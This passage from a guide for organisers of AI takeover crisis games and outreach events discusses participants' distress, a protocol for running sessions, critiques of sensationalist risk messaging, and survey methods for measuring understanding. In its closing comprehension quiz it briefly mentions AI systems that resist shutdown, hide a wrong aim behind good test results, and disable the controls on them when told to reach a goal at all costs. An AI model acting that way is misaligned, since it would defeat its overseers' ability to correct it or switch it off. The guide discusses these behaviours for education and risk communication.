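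| Share of posts that suggested | Three months before | Three months after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress or anxiety | 28.1% | 39.9% | 42% |
| Depression | 12.5% | 17.3% | 39% |

In a comparison sample of about 27 million posts from elsewhere, the share suggesting stress or anxiety hardly changed. When the researchers excluded schools in states that had a mass shooting during the period, both rises fell to about 30 per cent.

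These effects were large and lasted for months. But the software classified more than a quarter of posts as highly stressed before any drill had taken place, so it was probably counting a lot of everyday grumbling as stress, and it did not diagnose anyone. Many of the posts came from parents and neighbours, and children under 13 weren't allowed on Twitter. The volunteers may also have been more likely to remember drills that had upset people. Most importantly for an organiser, the researchers didn't record what kind of drill each school had held, so they couldn't compare calm walk-throughs with drills in which someone played a masked gunman.

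They also report a rise in civic engagement, which sounds like the greater intention to act that Schofield and Pavelchak found. They inferred this rise from more frequent use of words such as "we" and words about friends and work. This is weak evidence that drills make people more active, because parents who are furious about a drill also say "we".

Schools still see a need to prepare for shootings. A statewide study by the Maryland Center for School Safety found that drills helped with preparedness but needed more attention to emotional safety. The National Academies' expert review, *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), reports that school staff want fewer hyper-realistic simulations and more calm practice followed by discussion. An AI exercise has even less reason to be frightening. A school can argue that some distress is justified if a drill might save lives, but playing a minister in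 an AI exercise doesn't teach participants how to survive an AI takeover.

### Anxiety about AI

Nobody seems to have published a study of distress after an AI simulation. Organisers have only polls and therapists' reports, which concern people's feelings about AI in general.

Therapists are hearing more about fears of AI. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley who now discusses them regularly, including with clients who don't work in technology. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Therapists only meet people who have sought help, so their experience can't show how common these fears are.

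Young people have become more pessimistic about AI, but many of their fears are about more ordinary harms than extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of American adults under 30 felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) covers a Gallup survey in which people aged 14 to 29 were less hopeful and angrier about AI than a year earlier. In YouthLink Scotland's *UK Youth Poll 2026* (2026), young people ranked eight threats from AI. Job losses were their biggest fear overall, and 26 per cent ranked them first.

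Answers to polls and classroom questions can also overstate distress. Many of dvd's students expected to starve because of AI, but dvd describes their generation as prone to "hyperbolic despair". A raised hand may be a joke, an opinion about the economy or a sign that someone is in trouble, and a facilitator can find out which only by asking.

Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which people under more stress from AI technology were also more anxious. That stress accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in their anxiety. The study measured both only once, so anxious people may have found AI more stressful. Jo also reports that people who know more about AI tend to be less anxious about it. But teaching people about AI may not always calm them, because confidence in using a chatbot is very different from knowing how an AI might resist being switched off. According to Jo, imagined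 scenarios and experts' warnings can increase fears for humanity's future, and most takeover exercises consist of these.

### Fear and something to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Psychologists have studied fear appeals mostly in health campaigns, and find that they tend to work when people also see something effective they can do. The usual explanation is that a frightened person considers how serious the danger is, then whether anything would help and whether they could do it. If they see a way to reduce the danger, they are likely to try it. If they don't, they stay frightened and can feel better only by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated. A leaflet about house fires should therefore say where to get a smoke alarm.

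Steyaert (1985) applied this reasoning to *The Day After*. He expected viewers to become less willing to try to stop nuclear war, because the film would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people did feel less able to make a difference, but more of them intended to try. Perhaps the nuclear freeze campaign, which was active at the time, gave them something obvious to join. Some may also have told interviewers they would act and then not done so.

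Organisers of AI exercises can't offer participants a simple protective step, such as installing a smoke alarm, or a model like World Climate's that shows a class how much a law or a petition would reduce the risk. Even people inside the AI companies don't claim to have a solution. Axios reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

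People can still write to a politician about safety testing, support an organisation or work on the problem. These actions help mainly if they change what governments and companies do, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about which changes would help. People who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor may think some of the proposed remedies would do harm.

Campaigners face a particular temptation here, because a frightened audience will be inclined to accept the first remedy anyone offers. "Sign this and you will help save humanity" claims far more than anybody knows. It is more honest to hand out several options, each with the best argument against it, and to say something like this:

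> Nobody knows how likely this is. Some experts think our institutions can deal with it, and others think nobody has an adequate plan. If you want to do something, this sheet has suggestions, though one person's contribution will usually be small. You don't have to decide tonight, and it's fine to go home and think about something else.

This will comfort people less than a promise would, but they won't feel deceived when they read the news the next morning.

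### A course called "Are We Doomed?"

Students in a University of Chicago course spent about three hours every Thursday afternoon on subjects such as nuclear annihilation, climate catastrophe, biological threats and AI. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the computational scientist and sociologist James Evans taught the course, with a guest expert each week. The readings included a climate report and chapters of Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but the course also included the nuclear comedy *Dr. Strangelove* and the children's film *Wall-E*.

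Galchen's *New Yorker* article about the course describes a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton told several dozen students that he had timed his life perfectly, since he was 76 and would die before the end. They laughed. When someone asked how well safeguards on AI would work, he said, "My advice is to be seventy-six", and they laughed again. A student then asked which careers AI would eliminate, and Hinton recommended becoming a plumber.

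Nobody in the audience could use the remedy in Hinton's joke about safeguards. The students may have laughed because they were at ease, because a famous guest was being funny or because laughing was easier than thinking about what he had said. A facilitator therefore can't tell from people's laughter about extinction how they will feel later. Galchen wondered how young people take in so much talk of catastrophe and whether they think in terms of hope at all. She described her own response as "a Morse code of anxiety and calm", less intense than her feelings about her pets.

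A weekly course also has some advantages over a single session. Students had a week between classes to talk to friends, and a teacher who sees the same people regularly can notice when somebody changes or stops coming. The organiser of a one-off game needs another way to find out how participants are doing afterwards.

Teachers may need support as well. Holz told Galchen that his mood had been better when he first taught the course, during the pandemic, though he didn't say the course was to blame. In the study of school drills, posts by teachers were among those that changed most. A facilitator who runs an end-of-the-world scenario every weekend also hears the argument for existential risk far more often than any player.

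### When precautions mislead

Warnings may raise anxiety. If an invitation mentions "extremely disturbing material about the end of humanity", people learn how they are expected to feel before they know what the session involves. A nervous reader could take the wording as evidence that the organisers know something terrible, and it might attract somebody looking for a thrill. Schofield and Pavelchak's finding about non-viewers fits this objection, though a national controversy is much bigger than two lines in an email. A sensible invitation describes what will happen without predicting how people will feel.

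Softening the content can also mislead people. A facilitator who ends with "Don't worry, the experts have this in hand" has taken one side of a dispute because it is soothing. A sceptic's case belongs in the session because informed people believe it, and presenting it as a comfort makes it sound as if nobody would otherwise take it seriously.

A writer can make a scenario gentler without changing its claims. The earlier story about the emergency switch ends with people unable to stop the agent, but nobody dies. Adding a hospital full of corpses would make it more upsetting without better explaining how people lost control. A writer has to mention deaths that matter to the argument, but rarely has to describe them. However, a facilitator who secretly improves the odds on a dice roll because the players look miserable is changing the scenario's claims.

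### A protocol

Most of the steps below follow advice on school drills, and nobody has tested them on an AI exercise.

1. The organiser decides who is old enough. According to the National Academies, young children have trouble with abstract ideas, those of 10 to 13 are getting better at telling likely threats from other dangers, and those of 14 to 18 can generally reason about hypothetical situations. A cautious organiser would therefore keep takeover exercises for people of 14 and over, and tell parents beforehand. Children of 10 to 13 can learn about misalignment from the AI that went to the coin's old position, with no mention of extinction. Being able to follow an argument isn't the same as being able to cope with it, however, and posts linked to high schools changed more after drills than those linked to schools for younger children.

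2. Everyone gets a plain notice about a week ahead. For example: "You will play officials who lose control of an AI system. The story is invented. It ends with people losing power for good, and it mentions deaths but doesn't describe them. You can leave at any time without giving a reason, or study the same material on your own."

3. Students get a real choice. If the exercise counts towards a mark, the teacher should offer another task that takes as long and earns as much. The organiser shouldn't ask people to reveal a trauma or an illness in order to get out of it. In a survey that the National Academies cite, only 12 per cent of American teachers said that their school's drills were designed to meet the needs of pupils with past trauma, so an organiser shouldn't assume that a school has already thought about this.

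4. Players can leave without stopping the game. Each important role should have two people, so that one can go, and the facilitator says at the start that nobody will ask why. A second adult stays near the door in case somebody wants company.

5. Nobody stages anything that a participant could mistake for a real emergency. A surprise in the plot is fine, but a fake news alert on people's phones or an actor running in with a warning is not. Every handout should have "EXERCISE" printed across it, because players photograph handouts and post them online.

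6. The session ends with a discussion out of role. One student told the National Academies that it felt "a little dystopian" to have a shooting drill and go straight back to maths. The usual debriefing needs about ten more minutes for how people are feeling. The facilitator can ask what they will be doing that evening, and should allow them to say nothing. People who say that they aren't worried don't need persuading that they should be.

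7. The organiser gets in touch after two weeks and asks two questions. Has anything from the session made it harder to sleep, study, work or be with other people? Would you like somebody to contact you? At a school, the answers should go to a counsellor. Organisers aren't therapists, and should have the details of local services ready before the session. If anyone mentions suicide, at any point, someone should stay with them and get trained help immediately.

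An organiser who runs many sessions could also supply the missing evidence. Jo recommends standard questionnaires such as the GAD-7, which measures symptoms of anxiety. Participants could fill it in before the session and again two weeks later, and people on the waiting list could serve as a control group by filling it in at the same times. Someone qualified would have to read the answers promptly, since a few people will have high scores even if the exercise didn't cause them.

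## Avoiding sensationalism and the neglect of other AI harms

Some critics think that AI takeover stories do harm even when they don't leave audiences alarmed. They argue that dramatic scenarios misrepresent the danger, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, and advertise the power of the companies that build it. Critics often combine these claims, but each needs its own evidence, because an accurate scenario could still draw attention away from other subjects, and a company could profit from a true warning.

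The dispute became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios, his post drew more than 110 million views.

### Misstating the danger

In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. A considerable share of the papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, without showing how that could happen. Many also calculated the probability or date of a catastrophe, which Bareis and colleagues think gives guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity". Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics, and most described AI as continuing to improve without any outside constraints.

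The review is a good guide to mistakes scenario writers should avoid, but it doesn't refute the takeover argument. Carlsmith's six steps don't require a conscious machine, and *AI 2027* includes spies, factories and a committee of worried officials. Bareis and colleagues also searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their point about numbers does apply to crisis games. Players who see "one chance in three" may take it for a scientific result unless the facilitator says who chose the number.

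Critics can misstate a scenario too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* has two endings, and the book gives no year. Since an academic mistook a scenario for a firm prediction, students could easily do the same.

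The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI poses many real risks, but extinction by 2030 isn't one of them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, separates what Coxon knew from what he predicted. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, so he could report what people there think, but that didn't make him an expert on everything else he said. Marcus complains that the media rarely make this distinction. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise found that most coverage assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Organisers who invite former AI company employees to speak could ask what they saw before asking what they expect.

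### Advertising the companies

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that when people warn of extinction, investors hear that they are getting what they paid for, the most powerful technology in history, whether or not the speaker intends this. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

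Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI executives talk about existential risk as a deliberate strategy, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at a New York hotel and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking about future dangers instead of disputing present ones. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then stopped work. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of losing control of AI made those problems look small and let companies argue that only they could manage what they had built.

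Swoboda and colleagues find this strategy implausible because a frightened public tends to demand more regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. One of the paper's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a moratorium, so interests may affect this side of the argument as well.

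There is little evidence about whether the warnings help sales. AI shares fell during the alarm of September 2026, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI companies were in "full panic" about how much the public disliked AI, and had been before the latest warnings. These reports suggest that the warnings were not successful advertising, but a few bad days on the stock market can't settle the question, because investors who were alarmed in September might still remember months later which companies had seemed most powerful.

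Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The charge is more convincing as a claim about what the warnings do for companies than as one about what the speakers privately believe. But it doesn't show whether an AI could escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger, and he may be right or wrong regardless of who profits from his warnings.

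A scenario writer can still avoid giving companies free publicity. The earlier story about the emergency switch has a careless company, an AI that does ordinary work, and no brilliant characters, so it promotes AI companies much less than a story about brilliant engineers whose AI outwits the world would.

### Distraction from present harms

Lennard's article appeared in The Intercept shortly after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development. She found the timing of their calls suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and schools had begun to ban AI from classrooms. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms.

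Two weeks later the same outlet published an example of the harms that such talk might crowd out. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle complains that politicians and the press were asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but few were asking whether the Department of Defense would. His example is strong because it requires only that people trust the AI too much, not that the AI have aims of its own.

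In 2023, an editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, and that talk of doomsday lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, by Hanna and Bender, called for research and policy to concentrate on preventing people from using AI to hurt others. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that superintelligence may distract people because its wonderful stories make it easy to talk about, even though that doesn't make it the greatest risk.

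*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The two kinds of risk may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. The report about the Chinese ship would be an example, an ordinary AI error that could have brought two nuclear powers closer to war.

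### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether people can worry about both existential risk and immediate harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

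The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

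The table gives the average difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a big impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

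"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about anything else. In all groups of the third study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equal in impact, which suggests that many participants weren't picturing human extinction when they rated existential harms.

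The strongest evidence for the critics' view is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). People may find biased hiring software less serious when they have just read about the end of the world. But the drop didn't recur in the larger third study, whose results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A few headlines therefore seem unlikely to distract people much from other AI harms, though a small effect remains possible.

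Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since, and they leave the more important part of the charge untested. Participants read a few short texts once, which is very different from seeing months of front pages or spending four hours as a minister in a crisis game. They also gave ratings, and a person can rate every harm 9 out of 10, whereas newspapers, parliaments and foundations have to divide limited space, time and money among problems. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions.

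### Newspapers, laws and lesson time

The evidence about institutions consists mostly of examples, and both sides can use the same ones. Bareis and colleagues cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, as a sign that existential risk has begun to shape policy. The bill would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite the governor's veto of the bill as a sign that politicians haven't been distracted, and add that he signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems. Both readings are reasonable. A bill can take up a legislature's time even if it fails, but we would need to measure how legislators spent their time to know whether deepfakes got less attention because of it.

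Swoboda and colleagues also point out that Google searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had grown or held steady. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Up to then, at least, a present harm had drawn more public interest than warnings of extinction.

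Concern about other AI harms may even draw attention to existential risk. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Coxon's warning spread because people were already angry about data centres, whereas Hinton had no such backlash to build on in 2023. This is plausible, though AI had also become far more capable by the time of Coxon's warning. The obvious test would be to count news stories, parliamentary hearings and grants before and after September 2026, but nobody seems to have done so.

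An organiser does control one small budget, which is the audience's time. If a school has a single lesson on AI each year and spends it on a takeover game, its pupils won't learn how to recognise a deepfake, however concerned about deepfakes they say they are. A takeover game probably belongs in a course that has room for both. At a one-off event, the facilitator can at least say what is missing:

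> This evening is about how people might lose control of an AI system. It doesn't cover fraud, biased decisions, deepfakes or surveillance. Those are happening now, and leaving them out doesn't mean they matter less. The handout lists places to learn about them.

### When a real argument looks like science fiction

Dramatic warnings can also fail to persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers, who want the public to demand regulation, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to something that has never happened. They think films make this worse by leaving the impression that AI takeover is in the same category as superhero villains.

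That fits dvd's students and the undergraduates who found *AI 2027* too much like science fiction. But the three explanations come from research on other subjects, and a message can also fail because people find the argument weak. Part of the conclusion is also out of date. Less than a year after Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that warnings of extinction don't mobilise people, Coxon's post had drawn millions of views and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Those views don't amount to a movement, though, and nobody knows how many of the readers could explain the danger afterwards.

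They also discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*. They think a film about nuclear war could move people in 1983 because everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. AI takeover has no comparable precedent, so a scenario has to build on something its readers do know, such as a computer system that a hospital can't easily switch off.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create political demand for measures against AI risks in general. An organiser who follows this advice shouldn't advertise an evening about children and chatbots and then run a takeover game. Parents would have come for help with a different problem, and they may well conclude that the organiser thought the takeover argument too weak to advertise honestly.

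Sensational pictures can undermine careful wording. Jacobin illustrated Seymour's attack on AI doomsaying with a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*, which suits an article that calls extinction a fantasy. Organisers who put the same robot on a poster for a serious discussion support their critics' argument by making the risk look like fiction.

### Alarming words and trust in the speaker

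Nobody seems to have tested whether alarming or cautious wording about AI takeover changes how much people trust its source. In the closest study, by Hou and colleagues, articles about catastrophic risk lowered confidence in safety testing. But the study was about views of AI, not of the articles' writers, and it included those articles mainly to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

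Giving a precise number can reduce trust in a speaker. According to Axios, observers dismissed Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent either as a communications disaster or as "fear marketing", although prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years. If Bareis and colleagues are right about the aura of objectivity, a precise number can also lead people to trust a speaker more than the evidence justifies.

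Vague wording doesn't solve this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) added "if the worst fears come true" to its headline in brackets, and opened by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction. That phrase could mean one in a billion or nine in ten, so readers can't tell from it whether to ignore the story or worry about it.

An organiser with a long mailing list could test whether alarming invitations reduce trust. Half the list, chosen at random, would get an invitation saying that AI "will" escape control unless we act, and the other half would get one saying that experts disagree about whether it could. Both invitations would ask whether the reader would trust the organiser to present evidence against the organiser's own view. Attendance alone would be a misleading measure, because the alarming version might attract a bigger audience that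 trusts the organiser less.

### A checklist

These five checks work for a scenario, a film, an event or a news story. The second and fourth draw partly on questions that Bareis and colleagues propose for judging accounts of existential risk.

1. The title and picture match the claim. "Will AI kill us all?" above a robot with red eyes is wrong for an evening about shutdown switches. "How could people lose control of AI?" above a photograph of a data centre is duller but accurate.
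2. The text says how uncertain it is. Readers can tell recorded events from guesses, and any probability comes with its author, the outcome it covers and a date.
3. Somebody who disagrees gets to make their best argument in words they would accept. The news site Zeteo did this in September 2026, when it published a warning by Nate Soares one day and a rebuttal, Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the next. A reader who opened only one of the links still got only one side.
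4. The audience knows who paid and who stands to gain. This applies to campaign groups and foundations as well as AI companies.
5. Present harms are in the right place. If the story depends on them, it shows how. If it leaves them out, it says so, and it doesn't treat them as trifles beside extinction.

A scenario can pass all five tests and still be wrong about the future. The tests also apply to critics of sensationalism, so it is fair to apply them to Biddle's headline. According to the headline, AI nearly caused a war between the United States and China, and nobody seems to mind.

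The title overstates what the article shows. The military prepared to intercept a ship, but a war would have required the interception to go ahead, China to respond with force, and neither side to back down. CNN had also covered the incident ten days earlier, so it had not been ignored. The photograph is unrelated to the ship and shows protesters from the group Pause AI spinning a "Wheel of the Probability of Doom" in London.

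Biddle does little better on uncertainty. He says the incident could have led to human extinction, but the "almost" in the headline doesn't indicate how close it came. He criticises warnings about rogue AI for being vague about this kind of detail.

Biddle also presents his opponents' argument as weaker than it is. He says they think recent incidents point to computers with "bad intentions", but Carlsmith's fourth step doesn't require malice. Biddle's article would have confirmed the mistake made by the man next to Ana.

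The article easily passes the fourth check, since its author and outlet are clear and the caption names Pause AI. It does best on the fifth, because it reports a recorded failure of an existing system, involving people who could have decided differently, and explains why it matters. An accurate headline, such as "False AI report led US military to prepare to intercept Chinese ship", would have been alarming enough.

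## Measuring whether understanding improved

People may leave an event with the wrong idea of how an AI takeover would happen, even if its title is honest and it treats the doubts fairly. To find out, an organiser has to test what people can explain before and after the event, and compare them with similar people who didn't take part. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a takeover exercise. The closest is a survey by Kestin and Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026. It covered a talk and a discussion, so it shows how much an audience's opinions can change in about an hour without a simulation, but not what effect a simulation has.

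### An hour at Harvard

Soares summarised the argument of his book in about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people came to the talk. Of these, 129 answered a short anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The survey asked people to pick one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If we take the midpoint of each range, the average estimate among the 89 rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

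| Had heard of the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers changed the most, and so did their confidence in those answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Confidence fell among experts, but that drop comes from two people.

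The median estimate's rise from 50 to 70 per cent looks much larger than a 6-point change because a median can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. People also had to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This meant accepting much of Carlsmith's fifth step, so someone who was sure that governments would intervene could still have given a high figure. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask how familiar people were with the argument, so anyone who discovered during the talk that they knew less than they had thought may have been counted among the newcomers, in a higher row of the table.

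Without a control group, we can't rule out that some of the rise came from thinking about extinction for an hour or from seeing the question twice. There was also no follow-up, so we don't know whether the newcomers still gave the higher figure in April. Most importantly for a teacher, none of the questions tested comprehension, so the man next to Ana would have looked like a success and Ana like a failure.

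People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Kestin and Soares suggest this shows that they had really updated their beliefs. It may, but people can also become more confident in a mistaken belief.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they started at 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent in answer to a similar question that left out the assumption about intervention. About half of the audience is missing from the matched results, and if none of the missing people changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points. The audience survey's two authors had also been on stage, one as the speaker and the other as the moderator.

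The survey is still useful for comparison. A facilitator whose four-hour game raises newcomers' estimates by 12 points should know that a talk and a discussion have produced the same increase.

### Pressure to give the expected answer

By the end of the evening, everyone in the room knew what Soares thought. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

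The wording of a question can add to the pressure. Kestin and Soares asked people how far they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The pollster YouGov warns that agree-or-disagree questions suffer from acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree whatever the statement. Since 93 per cent agreed before the talk, there was also little room for agreement to rise. An organiser could instead name five dangers, including AI, and ask people to divide 100 hours of a government's time among them.

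Players in a small game probably feel more pressure to please the facilitator, because they have just spent an afternoon with her and may like her. She should leave the room while somebody else hands out the forms. If players write the same invented code word on the before and after forms, researchers can match their answers without names. It also helps to ask about a danger that the session didn't cover, such as a severe pandemic. If people's estimates for a pandemic also jump by 10 points, some of the rise in their AI estimates is probably due to mood or politeness.

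### "Did this change your mind?"

Many organisers skip the survey before the event and only ask people afterwards whether it changed their views. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* used this method in a pilot study of 100 people, who each read one of four short texts about AI risk. One text compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. The text took about three minutes to read, and 52 per cent of its readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned.

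That is 13 people out of 25, five of whom were Wilson's friends or family. With so few readers, the true figure for a larger group could be from about a third to 70 per cent. The study also had no comparison group that read nothing. Wilson reports a medium-sized effect on concern, but that statistic compares the four texts with one another and doesn't show how much reading them changed anybody. The differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

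A bigger problem is that people who are asked whether their views changed often answer a different question, about what they think now. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock studied questions about change in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) because pollsters use them all the time. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29 per cent of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock explain that these voters probably meant that they supported him anyway.

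Graham and Coppock tested how much this matters by running experiments in which a random half of the participants received a piece of information. In one, the information was an accusation of sexual harassment against a little-known Republican politician. When asked directly, 87 per cent of Democrats said that it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said that it made no difference. But in the experiment, the accusation hardly changed Democrats' support, which was presumably low already, and lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Across 20 such comparisons, answers to the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect 12 times.

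Someone who has worried about AI for years may therefore tick "much more concerned" after reading about the eight-year-old, only to say that they are very concerned. The problem could be smaller for AI than for American politics, since Graham and Coppock found less of it among people without a party. But it also occurs outside politics. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes an experiment in which 39 per cent of people said they had become more concerned about COVID when asked directly, compared with 17 per cent when asked a better question.

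An organiser who forgot to run a survey beforehand can use that better question. People first say how likely they think an AI takeover is, then how they would have answered if they hadn't come. Graham and Coppock found that this version got the direction of change wrong in only 3 of 20 comparisons, although people's guesses about how they would have answered were sometimes far off. It is still a substitute for surveying people before and after. The statistician Lumley (2022) recommends asking the same question each time rather than asking people whether they have changed, even though this can mean keeping a question that isn't the best one.

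### Five questions for both sides

Even a well-measured rise in concern doesn't show that understanding improved. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people read a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and stories about a single victim raised it more than versions based on statistics. *AI x-risk in the news* found that news items also raised average concern, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points depending on the outlet. If almost anything raises concern, an organiser can't use a rise to judge whether the explanation was any good.

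An earlier study went further and treated belief as the goal. According to *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, the researcher counted a video or article as effective if people ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards. One reader objected that he didn't want to measure his success by how many people "now have a new nightmare", and asked how else one could measure it.

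One way to measure understanding is to ask questions that well-informed sceptics and believers would answer the same way. These questions cover what the argument for existential risk from AI claims and what the evidence supports, so people can get full marks without accepting the argument.

| Question | Answer both would accept | Answer that shows a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent runs a warehouse. Nobody told it to protect itself. Why do some people think it might stop its owners switching it off? | It can't finish its work once it is off | It is afraid of dying, or hates its owners |
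| An AI system passes every test before release. How could it still have learned the wrong aim? | The right aim and the wrong one can lead to the same behaviour in every test | It couldn't, unless somebody hacked it |
| Suppose AI becomes far more capable. What is a good reason to think that people would still keep control? | Harm happens when people use a system, so courts, insurers and regulators can step in at many points | AI always does what its makers intend |
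| Researchers told AI models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled the controls on them. What does this show? | Models can do this when the instructions invite it, but we don't learn how often they would do it unasked | AI has started to take over, or it means nothing because it was a test |
| A group plays a crisis game ten times, and AI takes over in six. How likely does that make a real takeover? | The games can't tell us, because the designers chose the rules and the odds | About 60 per cent |

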